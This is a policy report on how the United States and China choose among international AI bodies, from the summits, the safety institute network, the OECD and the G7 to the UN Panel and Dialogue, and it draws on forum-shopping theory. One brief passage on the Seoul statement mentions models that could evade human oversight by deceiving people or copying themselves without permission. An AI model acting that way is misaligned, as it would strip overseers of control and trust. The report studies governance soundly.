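# How the United States and China choose between international AI bodies: safety institutes, the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations

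## The international bodies that deal with AI, and where the two powers sit

In international AI governance, governments agree on principles for artificial intelligence, compare test methods, commission scientific reports and, rarely, make law. The first widely adopted text was the AI Principles, issued in May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market democracies. The work spread quickly after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. A government with a question about AI can now take it to a UN assembly, a summit, a group of allies, a network of testing bodies or a two-country hotline. This report uses "venue" for any body, forum or channel in which governments deal with AI together. No treaty ranks the venues, and their subjects and memberships overlap.

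The United States and China matter more than other governments because the technology is concentrated in their countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. The two countries sit together in some international bodies but not in others. China has also begun to build its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai.

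Very little of what these bodies produce is legally binding. The main exception is the framework convention on AI adopted in May 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, describes the convention as the first binding international agreement regulating AI. The other bodies produce declarations, reports, test methods and voluntary codes.

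### The AI summits and frontier risk

The summits are the least formal of the venues, with no members and no charter. The host government invites whom it likes, and the meeting usually ends with a non-binding declaration. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026.

The Bletchley summit also supplied the vocabulary for AI's gravest dangers. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Because the definition is relative to current technology, a model at the frontier in 2023 no longer qualifies. The signatories saw two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and unintended problems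 with control. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Frontier risk here means the danger of severe harm from the most capable AI models, through misuse (a cyberattack, a biological weapon) or loss of human control. The ministers' statement from Seoul, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers models that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Bias, privacy, lost jobs and unequal access to AI are also serious and take up much of what the venues publish, but they are not frontier risk in this sense.

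Different groups of countries signed the four declarations. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley text. The Seoul summit produced two intergovernmental texts, a leaders' declaration from ten countries and the EU and a ministerial statement from 27 countries and the EU. The United States joined both, but China joined neither. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did join the safety pledges that companies made there, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*.

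The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed the summit statement and the United States and Britain did not. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a total of 61. The United States and Britain refused on different grounds. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance, while the US vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation (DW, 2025).

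The United States and China again joined in endorsing a summit declaration in New Delhi. The text that the Indian government circulated, for example in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists both among its endorsers, which total 87 countries and two international organisations. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 endorsers in all, and a later article in the Indian government magazine New India Samachar, *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), gives 91.

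The New Delhi declaration deals with access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth. It has a short passage on secure and trustworthy systems, which favours voluntary measures led by industry, but it does not use the words "frontier" or "safety". Of the four summits, only the first, at Bletchley, produced a text on frontier risk that both powers endorsed.

### The safety institute network

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their dangers. At the Seoul summit, the ten countries and the EU declared an ambition to build an international network of these institutes "among key partners". A slightly different group, with Kenya but without Germany or Italy, launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists the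 founding members as testing bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, plus the European Commission. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The American member is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST. The network's founders planned to share research, develop common ways to test advanced models, run joint testing exercises, agree on how to interpret the results, and share tools with countries outside the network. These plans make the network the most technical of the venues, and probably the one that works most directly with the models. However, it does not license or forbid anything, and nearly every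 commitment in its founding statement is qualified by "as appropriate" or similar words.

### The OECD and the G7

The OECD has 38 member countries. A state joins only if the existing members unanimously invite it, after a long review of its laws and policies. The United States is a founding member, and China is not a member. The organisation's AI Principles, revised in May 2024, are a non-binding recommendation to governments on what trustworthy AI requires. Non-members may also adhere to them, and in June 2019 the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's.

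The G7 is smaller and has no application procedure. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU also takes part. China is not a member. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, and a different member presides each year. The host can invite guests, and France brought Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea into the discussions at the 2026 summit in Évian. Both the OECD and the G7 are like-minded groupings, which admit states because those states share values, alliances or economic interests.

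The G7's main work on AI is the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks that began during Japan's presidency in 2023. In October of that year, the talks produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes the code as heavily weighted towards reducing risk. Its measures include testing for biological threats, investing in cybersecurity and evaluating whether models might replicate themselves. The seven governments agreed on what companies should do, but a company that ignores the code faces no penalty under it. Companies can publish how they apply the code through a later reporting framework run by the OECD.

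### The UN Panel, the UN Dialogue and the ITU

All 193 member states of the United Nations have a seat and a vote in its General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. In September 2024 the members agreed the Global Digital Compact, a plan for cooperation on digital technology, which committed them to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue). On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set out how the two bodies would be established and run.

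The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. A state can let a resolution pass this way without liking it, but the American delegation was willing to object openly. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. It did not demand a vote on the AI resolution.

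The UN Panel consists of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They disclose conflicts of interest and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. Governments have no seats on the Panel, but they control who joins it through the General Assembly, which appoints the experts from a list recommended by the Secretary-General and balanced by region and gender. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel. The Assembly appointed the 40 on 12 February 2026, after the United States requested a recorded vote and voted against. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), two of the experts come from the United States and two from China.

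The Panel's task is to assess and synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, in an annual report and shorter thematic briefs. It does not test models itself. Its first co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the Panel's role in providing evidence.

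The UN Dialogue handles policy and is open to every member state, as well as companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Delegates in Geneva discussed four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries with and without it, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Frontier risk falls mainly under the third theme, so it gets only part of the meeting's time. The Dialogue can hear the Panel's findings and look for consensus, but it cannot issue binding rules. Its future is also less secure than the Panel's. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, while the Panel's runs for three years.

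Military AI lies outside these arrangements. The United Nations' July 2025 negotiating draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, is much older than the other bodies. Nearly every state belongs to it, including the United States and China, and companies and universities can join its technical work. Its standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. The ITU runs the yearly AI for Good summit in Geneva and has begun work on AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and buyers use to compare models. At the 2026 summit, a Chinese state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched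 an initiative to pool evaluation methods and resources across countries. Some AI testing work therefore takes place in a body that both powers belong to, although the ITU is not a safety institute.

### Who belongs to what

The table is current as of December 2026. For the summits, the two middle columns show whether each government signed the final declaration.

| Body | United States | China | Who may join | Kind of output |
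|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute network | Founding member, now through CAISI | Not a member | Government AI testing bodies; no admission procedure in the founding statement | Shared test methods, joint tests, guidance |
| OECD (AI Principles) | Member | Not a member | States that the members unanimously invite; non-members may adhere to the Principles | Non-binding principles, reports |
| G7 (Hiroshima Process) | Member | Not a member | Seven fixed members, with the EU; the host invites guests | Declarations, voluntary code for companies |
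| UN Panel | Two experts; voted against the appointments | Two experts | Individuals whom the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | Annual report, thematic briefs |
| UN Dialogue | Entitled to attend; sent a working-level official in 2026 | Entitled to attend | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Policy discussion, no binding rules |
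| ITU | Member | Member | States; companies and universities may join the technical work | Voluntary technical standards, yearly AI summit |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Signed | Signed | By the host's invitation | Non-binding declaration on frontier risk |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Signed both texts | Signed neither | By the host's invitation | Non-binding leaders' and ministers' texts |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | By the host's invitation | Non-binding statement |
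| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | By the host's invitation | Non-binding declaration |

China is absent only from bodies whose members choose one another and, in the case of Seoul, from texts that others drew up at an invitation-only meeting. The United States belongs to every standing organisation in the table, but has objected by refusing to sign in Paris and voting against the Panel's members in New York.

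### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

The two governments were once closer at the United Nations than they are now. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted and steered through the negotiations. Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that it passed without a vote and had 123 co-sponsors, including China. The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase the Americans took from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It urged respect for human rights in the use of AI, domestic safeguards, and help for developing countries that lack the technology.

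China's resolution passed on 1 July, also by consensus. It dealt with capacity-building, which in UN usage means giving poorer countries the skills, equipment and knowledge to use a technology for themselves. More than 140 states sponsored it, and the United States supported it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and said that China looked forward to closer cooperation on AI.

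This exchange shows that both governments then regarded the General Assembly as a useful place to lead on AI, and that each would back a text with the other's name on it. Doing so required little of either government, because both resolutions left military AI aside and neither was binding. According to the legal note for the American Society of International Law, the American resolution created no rules and proposed no form of international governance. The two governments also still disagreed openly over technology. The Chinese text called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu used the occasion to attack a proposed US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips.

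Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) were similarly sceptical in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published early that year. They noted that each power had supported the other's resolution, but judged direct cooperation between the two "tentative and narrow". They expected the deepest cooperation on AI to come from alliances of like-minded countries, because wider bodies have less common ground.

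In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the presidency and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The new administration was wary of international rules that might slow American companies, and it gave lower priority to several cooperative efforts that Biden's officials had led.

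## What forum shopping is, and how it differs from leaving, being shut out or building a rival

When a government works through one international body and avoids another, it may be forum shopping, which means choosing the body it expects to give it the result it wants. It may also have quit the other body, lack the right to join it, or have founded a rival. These cases look alike on a membership list, but their causes and remedies differ. For instance, an invitation would help a state that the members have kept out, but not one that stays away by choice.

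### The regime complex

In international relations, a regime is the set of principles, rules and decision-making procedures that states expect one another to follow on an issue such as trade or the ozone layer. Researchers long studied each regime separately, as if no other regime covered the same issue. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) argued that this approach no longer matched the facts. They found that the rules on who owns seeds, plant extracts and plant genes were spread across five clusters of international agreements, which different officials had negotiated in different places. They called these clusters together a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

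In that definition, the overlap is partial because each institution handles some matters that the others also handle and some that they do not. "Nonhierarchical" means that governments have not agreed on a ranking of the institutions, so if two sets of rules conflict, neither automatically prevails. Alter and Meunier (2009), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, point out that domestic rules can be just as tangled, but the lack of hierarchy makes it harder to say who has authority over an international issue.

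The venues for AI fit the definition, although research on them is recent. In 2023, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues wrote in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that political scientists had paid more attention to AI's applications than to the emerging architecture of global regulation. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025) then mapped that architecture in *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence*. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), reports that the 2025 study coded more than a hundred institutions and found that the field had no hierarchy, was concentrated in Europe and was only weakly differentiated by function. Geith had outlined a similar mapping in an earlier conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*. It describes a regime complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy,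 and tracks AI institutions from 2015 to 2024.

The weak division of labour is the most useful of these findings for a study of venue choice. When many bodies do similar work, a government can often take the same problem to any of several. But a count of institutions shows how many venues exist, not how governments choose among them. The mapping also covers how the institutions relate to one another but not what they value, and it stops before the newest bodies appeared.

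### Forum shopping and its neighbours

Forum shopping here means that a state which could take the same issue to several venues chooses the one it expects to give the outcome it prefers. Lawyers use the phrase for plaintiffs who file in the court most likely to rule for them. The political scientist Judith Kelley's study of election monitoring, in Alter and Meunier's symposium, offers a close international parallel. Several organisations send observers to elections, and some governments invited the ones they thought would issue the most favourable verdict.

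Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the term more broadly. They list four forms of forum shopping:

- moving an issue from one venue to another
- abandoning an organisation
- creating a new venue
- working in several organisations at once so that they compete

The first had already happened in AI. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and after the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, the negotiations moved to the OECD. Cihon and colleagues also note that a government may have motives unrelated to the substance of the rules, such as gaining influence or quieting critics at home by sending their cause to a forum that has no power to act on it.

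Such a broad list is convenient for a historian, but it groups a government that picks the friendlier of two existing bodies with one that leaves a body without joining another. Political scientists had already drawn finer distinctions.

Regime shifting is moving an issue from one existing venue to another in order to change the resulting rules. Alter and Meunier distinguish it from forum shopping, in which a government seeks a favourable decision on a particular problem and may leave the wider rules as they are. One move can be both, because forum shopping describes how a government picked the venue and regime shifting describes what it hoped to do there. Raustiala and Victor describe a related tactic, strategic inconsistency, in which states write a rule in one venue that contradicts a rule in another, to put pressure on the older rule.

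Competitive regime creation means founding a new institution to contest the rules or membership of existing ones. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, give the example of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, one of several bodies through which donor governments, international organisations and private foundations challenged the World Health Organization's monopoly of authority over health. Under their criteria, an institution with its own rules must already exist, a dissatisfied coalition must shift its effort to a challenger, and the challenger's rules must conflict with the old ones or significantly modify them. They exclude bodies that an existing organisation sets up itself. Guey and colleagues, who coded fifteen AI institutions, apply the term to China's new organisation in Shanghai.

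Founding a body differs from forum shopping because a government cannot choose a venue that does not yet exist. Once the body opens, though, every other government eligible to join has one more venue to choose from.

Plain exit means that a state leaves a body, or declines to take part, without bringing the issue to another international venue. It may rely on domestic law or drop the matter. Morse and Keohane borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining from within), and observe that governments often do something in between, keeping their seat but withdrawing part of their support.

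An excluded state has no choice to make, because the members will not admit it or the body has no application process. China cannot apply to join the G7, so its absence is not evidence of its preferences. Many cases are less clear. A government may be able to join only by changing laws or policies that it values more than membership, and then both the members' conditions and its own decision keep it out.

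Morse and Keohane explain why a dissatisfied government might move to another institution instead of bargaining for change where it is. Suppose a coalition cannot change an institution's policy from within. If it has nowhere else to go, the policy stays in place. If it has an alternative and the other members believe the coalition will use it, they should normally concede, since their institution would otherwise lose authority. An open contest becomes possible if they doubt the threat, or if someone with a veto blocks the concession. A government with a credible alternative may therefore get its way without moving, so a record of actual moves will understate how much the choice of venues is worth to it.

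### Three tests

Forum shopping is the most discussed consequence of overlapping institutions, but Alter and Meunier doubt that it is the most common. They cite the political scientist Christina Davis, who suggests that governments have fewer real opportunities to shop than scholars imagine. A claim of forum shopping should therefore meet three conditions:

1. The venues cover the same issue.
2. The state could really use either of them.
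3. The outcome that the state expected there explains its choice.

If two bodies do not deal with the same issue, a government that attends one or both may only be following a division of labour. "AI" is too broad to count as a shared issue, because a body that trains officials in poor countries is no substitute for one that tests whether models can help build a weapon.

Access depends on capacity as well as membership. A state that may speak in a venue but lacks the staff to follow its technical work cannot use it as a richer state can. If a state lacks access, its case is one of exclusion or incapacity and does not count as forum shopping, whatever its government says it prefers.

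The hardest condition to establish is that the state expected a better outcome in the venue it chose, because it is circular to infer that expectation from the choice itself. Better evidence would be that the government had repeatedly lost in the venue it left, that officials had explained their reasons beforehand, or that the government went back when the prospects changed. An analyst also has to rule out other explanations, such as lower cost, habit, better expertise, or a ministry's preference for the meetings it already attends.

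### How patents and copyright became trade rules

The best-studied case concerns intellectual property (patents, copyright and trademarks). In the 1970s the main international venue for patent rules was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where members negotiated over the Paris Convention, the principal patent treaty. Cihon and colleagues recount that developed states had resisted attempts to take up the subject in the UN Conference on Trade and Development, and had tried to push it to WIPO instead.

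By the end of the decade WIPO no longer suited American companies. They complained that developing countries gave their inventions too little protection, and asked for a stronger Paris Convention. Developing countries wanted the convention revised to give them lower minimum standards and, as Sell (2010) relates in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, more freedom to use compulsory licensing for drugs, in which a government lets others make a patented product without the owner's consent. Every country had one vote, and by 1985 the talks had failed.

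The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), was the obvious alternative only in hindsight. Sell points out that trade negotiators remove barriers to competition, while a patent creates a temporary monopoly. Makers of luxury trademarked goods had tried to get an agreement against counterfeits into the previous round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, but they made their proposal at the last minute and there was no consensus. In 1986 the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, was still complaining that companies in Canada, Europe and Japan were not pressing their governments on the subject. American copyright owners feared that negotiators would bargain away their interests in a large package, and preferred pressure on one country at a time.

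The Uruguay Round of trade talks opened that year. Its founding declaration put intellectual property on the agenda "without prejudice to other complementary initiatives" at WIPO and elsewhere, and developing countries thought they could confine the talks on it mainly to counterfeit goods. A 1988 trade law then moved intellectual property to the top of the American trade agenda, and the United States widened the talks through negotiation and the threat of trade sanctions.

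Tying intellectual property to the wider trade deal finally settled the matter. The GATT Secretariat prepared a text on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and a country that refused it would also lose the deal's tariff cuts. In 1994 governments adopted an almost identical text as the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). It set minimum standards for every WTO member and allowed governments to enforce them through the WTO's dispute procedure. All but the least developed countries had to bring their laws into line by 2005.

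The American move meets all three conditions. It meets the first because by the late 1980s negotiators in both venues were arguing about how much patent protection a country must provide. Intellectual property was not naturally a trade issue, though, and companies and officials had spent years making it one. The United States could use either venue, and it never left WIPO. The evidence on outcomes is also strong, because the developed countries had already reached deadlock in a forum where they could be outvoted, and in the trade talks they could offer or withhold access to their markets.

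Sell's account complicates this picture of a government calmly comparing two forums. The people who designed TRIPS were surprised at how much they won, so they can have expected no more than better odds. Sell argues that the American preference for the trade venue developed gradually, as lobbyists gave the Trade Representative's office new powers and the office brought the lobbyists together. On this view, the available venue helped form the preference that now seems to explain the choice. But the companies already wanted stronger protection when they failed at WIPO, which is enough to explain why they looked elsewhere.

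The case was also one of regime shifting, since the developed countries wanted new rules for everyone and got them. Developing countries, however, could stay in WIPO only by giving up the trade benefits. The threat of exclusion from the trade venue had weakened their votes in WIPO.

*Regime Shifting* (Helfer 2004) describes how developing countries and their allies then took the dispute over intellectual property to bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose officials were more sympathetic. They used statements from those bodies, including the World Health Organization, to seek exceptions in the WTO. When the WTO's talks later stalled, WIPO partly recovered its role as the venue for new intellectual property treaties. Morse and Keohane attribute this to the lack of a viable alternative in the WTO. The return to WIPO supports the explanation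 that states choose forums based on the outcomes they expect.

### Why entry rules differ

Governments have reason to forum shop because venues differ in their members, procedures and powers. Venues differ partly because governments design them to. Guey and colleagues summarise *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) as arguing that features such as who may join and how members decide respond to the kind of cooperation problem the institution is meant to solve.

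The argument also suggests roughly how founders will set membership rules. If the danger is that members will take the benefits and break the rules, founders have a reason to screen entrants and keep the power to refuse them. If a body exists to spread a common technical standard, open membership makes sense because each additional adopter makes the standard more useful. Founders who want to speak for the world also need open membership, even if it slows them down. A coalition that founds a challenger to an existing body may, as Morse and Keohane observe, admit only states with similar preferences to avoid bringing in the disagreement it was trying to escape.

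Each choice involves a tradeoff that Cihon and colleagues call the dilemma of breadth against depth. An institution can usually have many members or demanding rules, but seldom both. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations few so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. The other parties accepted a weaker text for everyone, but American participation proved temporary.

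Raustiala and Victor's study of seeds and plant genes shows how entry rules influence which forum governments choose. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization was open to all states, and developing countries dominated it. In 1983 they used it to declare plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind, meaning that nobody owned them. The United States and, to a lesser extent, the European Union preferred the trade talks, where entry was harder and they could tie intellectual property to market access.

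Membership is only part of the explanation. The WTO and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity had broadly the same members, yet produced diverging rules on who should profit from plants. Trade ministries negotiated the WTO rules, while environment ministries negotiated the convention. A government can therefore hold different positions in two venues without any strategy, because different departments represent it. An analyst who looks only at which country took a position, and not which department, could easily mistake this for forum shopping.

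### Whether forum shopping does harm

Critics' first objection is that forum shopping favors the powerful. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful shifts of forum. The intellectual property case shows that a large market helps because it makes both the alternative and the threat credible. Rich states can also afford to send experts to every meeting, while poor ones have to choose which to attend, and civil society groups face the same costs. Daniel Drezner, who wrote the conclusion to Alter and Meunier's symposium, argued that complexity may well benefit the powerful more than others.

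Helfer's evidence points the other way, since developing countries that had lost in the WTO found four other regimes in which to question its rules. According to Alter and Meunier, they secured more flexibility than American and European business interests may have liked, and could resist some of Washington's demands for even stricter bilateral deals. But TRIPS itself did not change fundamentally. The developing countries gained some leverage, but much less than the United States had obtained by the same method.

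A second complaint is about the quality of the rules. Competing election monitors clustered in capital cities, where the press was, and governments used their conflicting reports to justify suspect elections. Separate bodies can also unintentionally work against each other. For years the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, although these gases strongly warm the climate. They eventually amended the protocol to address the conflict. But Kelley also found that rival election monitors brought in more resources and offered a way around deadlock, and that fewer states might have let observers in if the UN had become the leading monitor.

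Opponents of a rule can delay it by moving it from forum to forum until the pressure fades. Supporters can avoid delay by leaving a deadlocked forum, as campaigners against landmines did when they took their cause outside the existing weapons talks and obtained the Ottawa Treaty. Small groups tend to agree faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree tariff cuts of 26%, whereas the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree cuts of 38%. These figures from Cihon and colleagues exaggerate the effect of size, because the later negotiators were also writing rules on many other subjects, including intellectual property (TRIPS).

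Defenders of fragmentation also argue that several institutions can try different methods, learn from each other and survive one another's failures, while a single central body that fails may discredit the whole effort. A rival can also force an established institution to improve. From 2001 the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of terrorism suspects whose assets every state had to freeze, and gave the people on it little chance to contest their listing. European courts repeatedly struck down the EU's rules for carrying out the sanctions. The Security Council responded by creating an independent reviewer in 2009 and strengthening the office in 2011. Morse and Keohane report that 26 people had come off the list by this route by 2013, and only three requests had failed.

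Cases like this one support the argument in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* that a challenge can help cooperation in the long run, even though it reduces everyone's gains in the short run. Because the challengers lose too, the challenge convinces the other side that they are serious, and so can reopen stalled negotiations. The argument depends on the two sides eventually reaching an agreement. The WTO did grow out of a scattered set of trade agreements, but Cihon and colleagues point out that this took decades, including many years of forum shopping and inaction.

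For AI, most proposals accept that there will be several venues. Kerry and colleagues consider consolidation premature, because no single body could keep up with such a varied and fast-moving technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, likewise calls for several institutions with different memberships, each suited to a different function. Cihon and colleagues are less sure that separate institutions will work well together. Computing power and expertise are concentrated in few places, which gives the states that hold them unusual influence when they choose a forum. Those states are also the most likely to resist global rules. A small group can agree quickly without them, as the landmine campaigners did, but its rules will not cover the governments and companies that build the most capable systems.

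## What the United States rejects at the United Nations, and what it still does there

Since September 2025 American officials have repeatedly said that they "totally reject" global governance of AI. This could mean that they reject only international control of the technology, such as binding rules or licences, or that they also reject UN bodies that only write reports and hold meetings. The officials' wording has mostly fitted the narrower meaning, but American votes and attendance have come closer to the broader one.

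### From silence to a vote against

The United States did not oppose the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue when the General Assembly created them on 26 August 2025. The United Nations summary of the meeting includes comments on the AI text from Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, and from Denmark, speaking for the EU, but none from the American delegate. She did oppose the text on the Commonwealth of Independent States, saying that it duplicated existing work and distracted the UN from peace and security. A colleague made the same argument about AI six months later. The White House had already criticised international AI bodies in its AI Action Plan in July, so the delegation had a policy it could have cited.

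The negotiators had also left both bodies weak. Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue is a discussion platform that meets for at most two days a year. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the text as a compromise on the minimum that all the negotiators could accept. A government that disliked UN rules for AI therefore had little to lose by letting the resolution pass.

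Four weeks later the American position hardened. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and global governance of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had just asked the Council for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", according to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Klare (2025) notes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that many other speakers also wanted formal limits on military AI.

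Kratsios presented American law as the safeguard for American military systems and urged Council members to spread AI through "dealmaking and diplomacy". He also said that ideological fixations, including "so-called existential risk", endangered progress. The next day the UN launched the Dialogue in New York. According to CSIS, the United States was absent, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

In October the American delegation took the same position in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

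The vote on the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 is more revealing, because the proposal involved no control of AI. The United States lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to AP (2026). Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate alleged that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

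Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, explained the American vote. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, quotes the American objection that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN could correct some of what Lovelace complained about. She opposed the Panel "as currently constituted" and called the selection of its members non-transparent. But she also said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and no change in the selection procedure would meet that objection.

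Later that month, at the New Delhi summit, Kratsios dropped the earlier reference to centralised control and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he accused the UN Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", although its first full session was more than four months away. He also advised governments against joining international efforts that were either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. This was the broad reading of the phrase, since he was objecting even to symbolic bodies that have no control.

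The United States nevertheless took part in the Dialogue when it met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Other governments sent more senior people. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States had sent a more senior delegation to the summit in New Delhi. Kratsios led it, and it included two under secretaries and an ambassador, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

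At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and likened people who warn about the technology to those who warn about climate change (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He also said that "we have to be careful". According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he promised to watch AI closely through the US Department of Justice.

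Earlier that day Guterres had called on the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. Sharing information would leave each government free to make its own rules, so it is unclear from Trump's words about control whether he would refuse to do it. Washington agreed to bilateral talks with Beijing the same month, which shows that he was willing to discuss AI with a rival government.

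### The American argument and the replies to it

Together, the speeches contain four premises: sovereign states should make AI rules, the UN lacks the mandate and competence to make them, global bodies slow innovation, and rival governments can capture those bodies.

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He favoured rules for specific sectors and uses, which national legislators can write. In NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, had already called it a misrepresentation to say that the UN was moving into regulation, which he said would remain with sovereign jurisdictions. He was right about the two new bodies. The Panel makes no rules and the Dialogue binds no one, so a government gives up no legal power by taking part.

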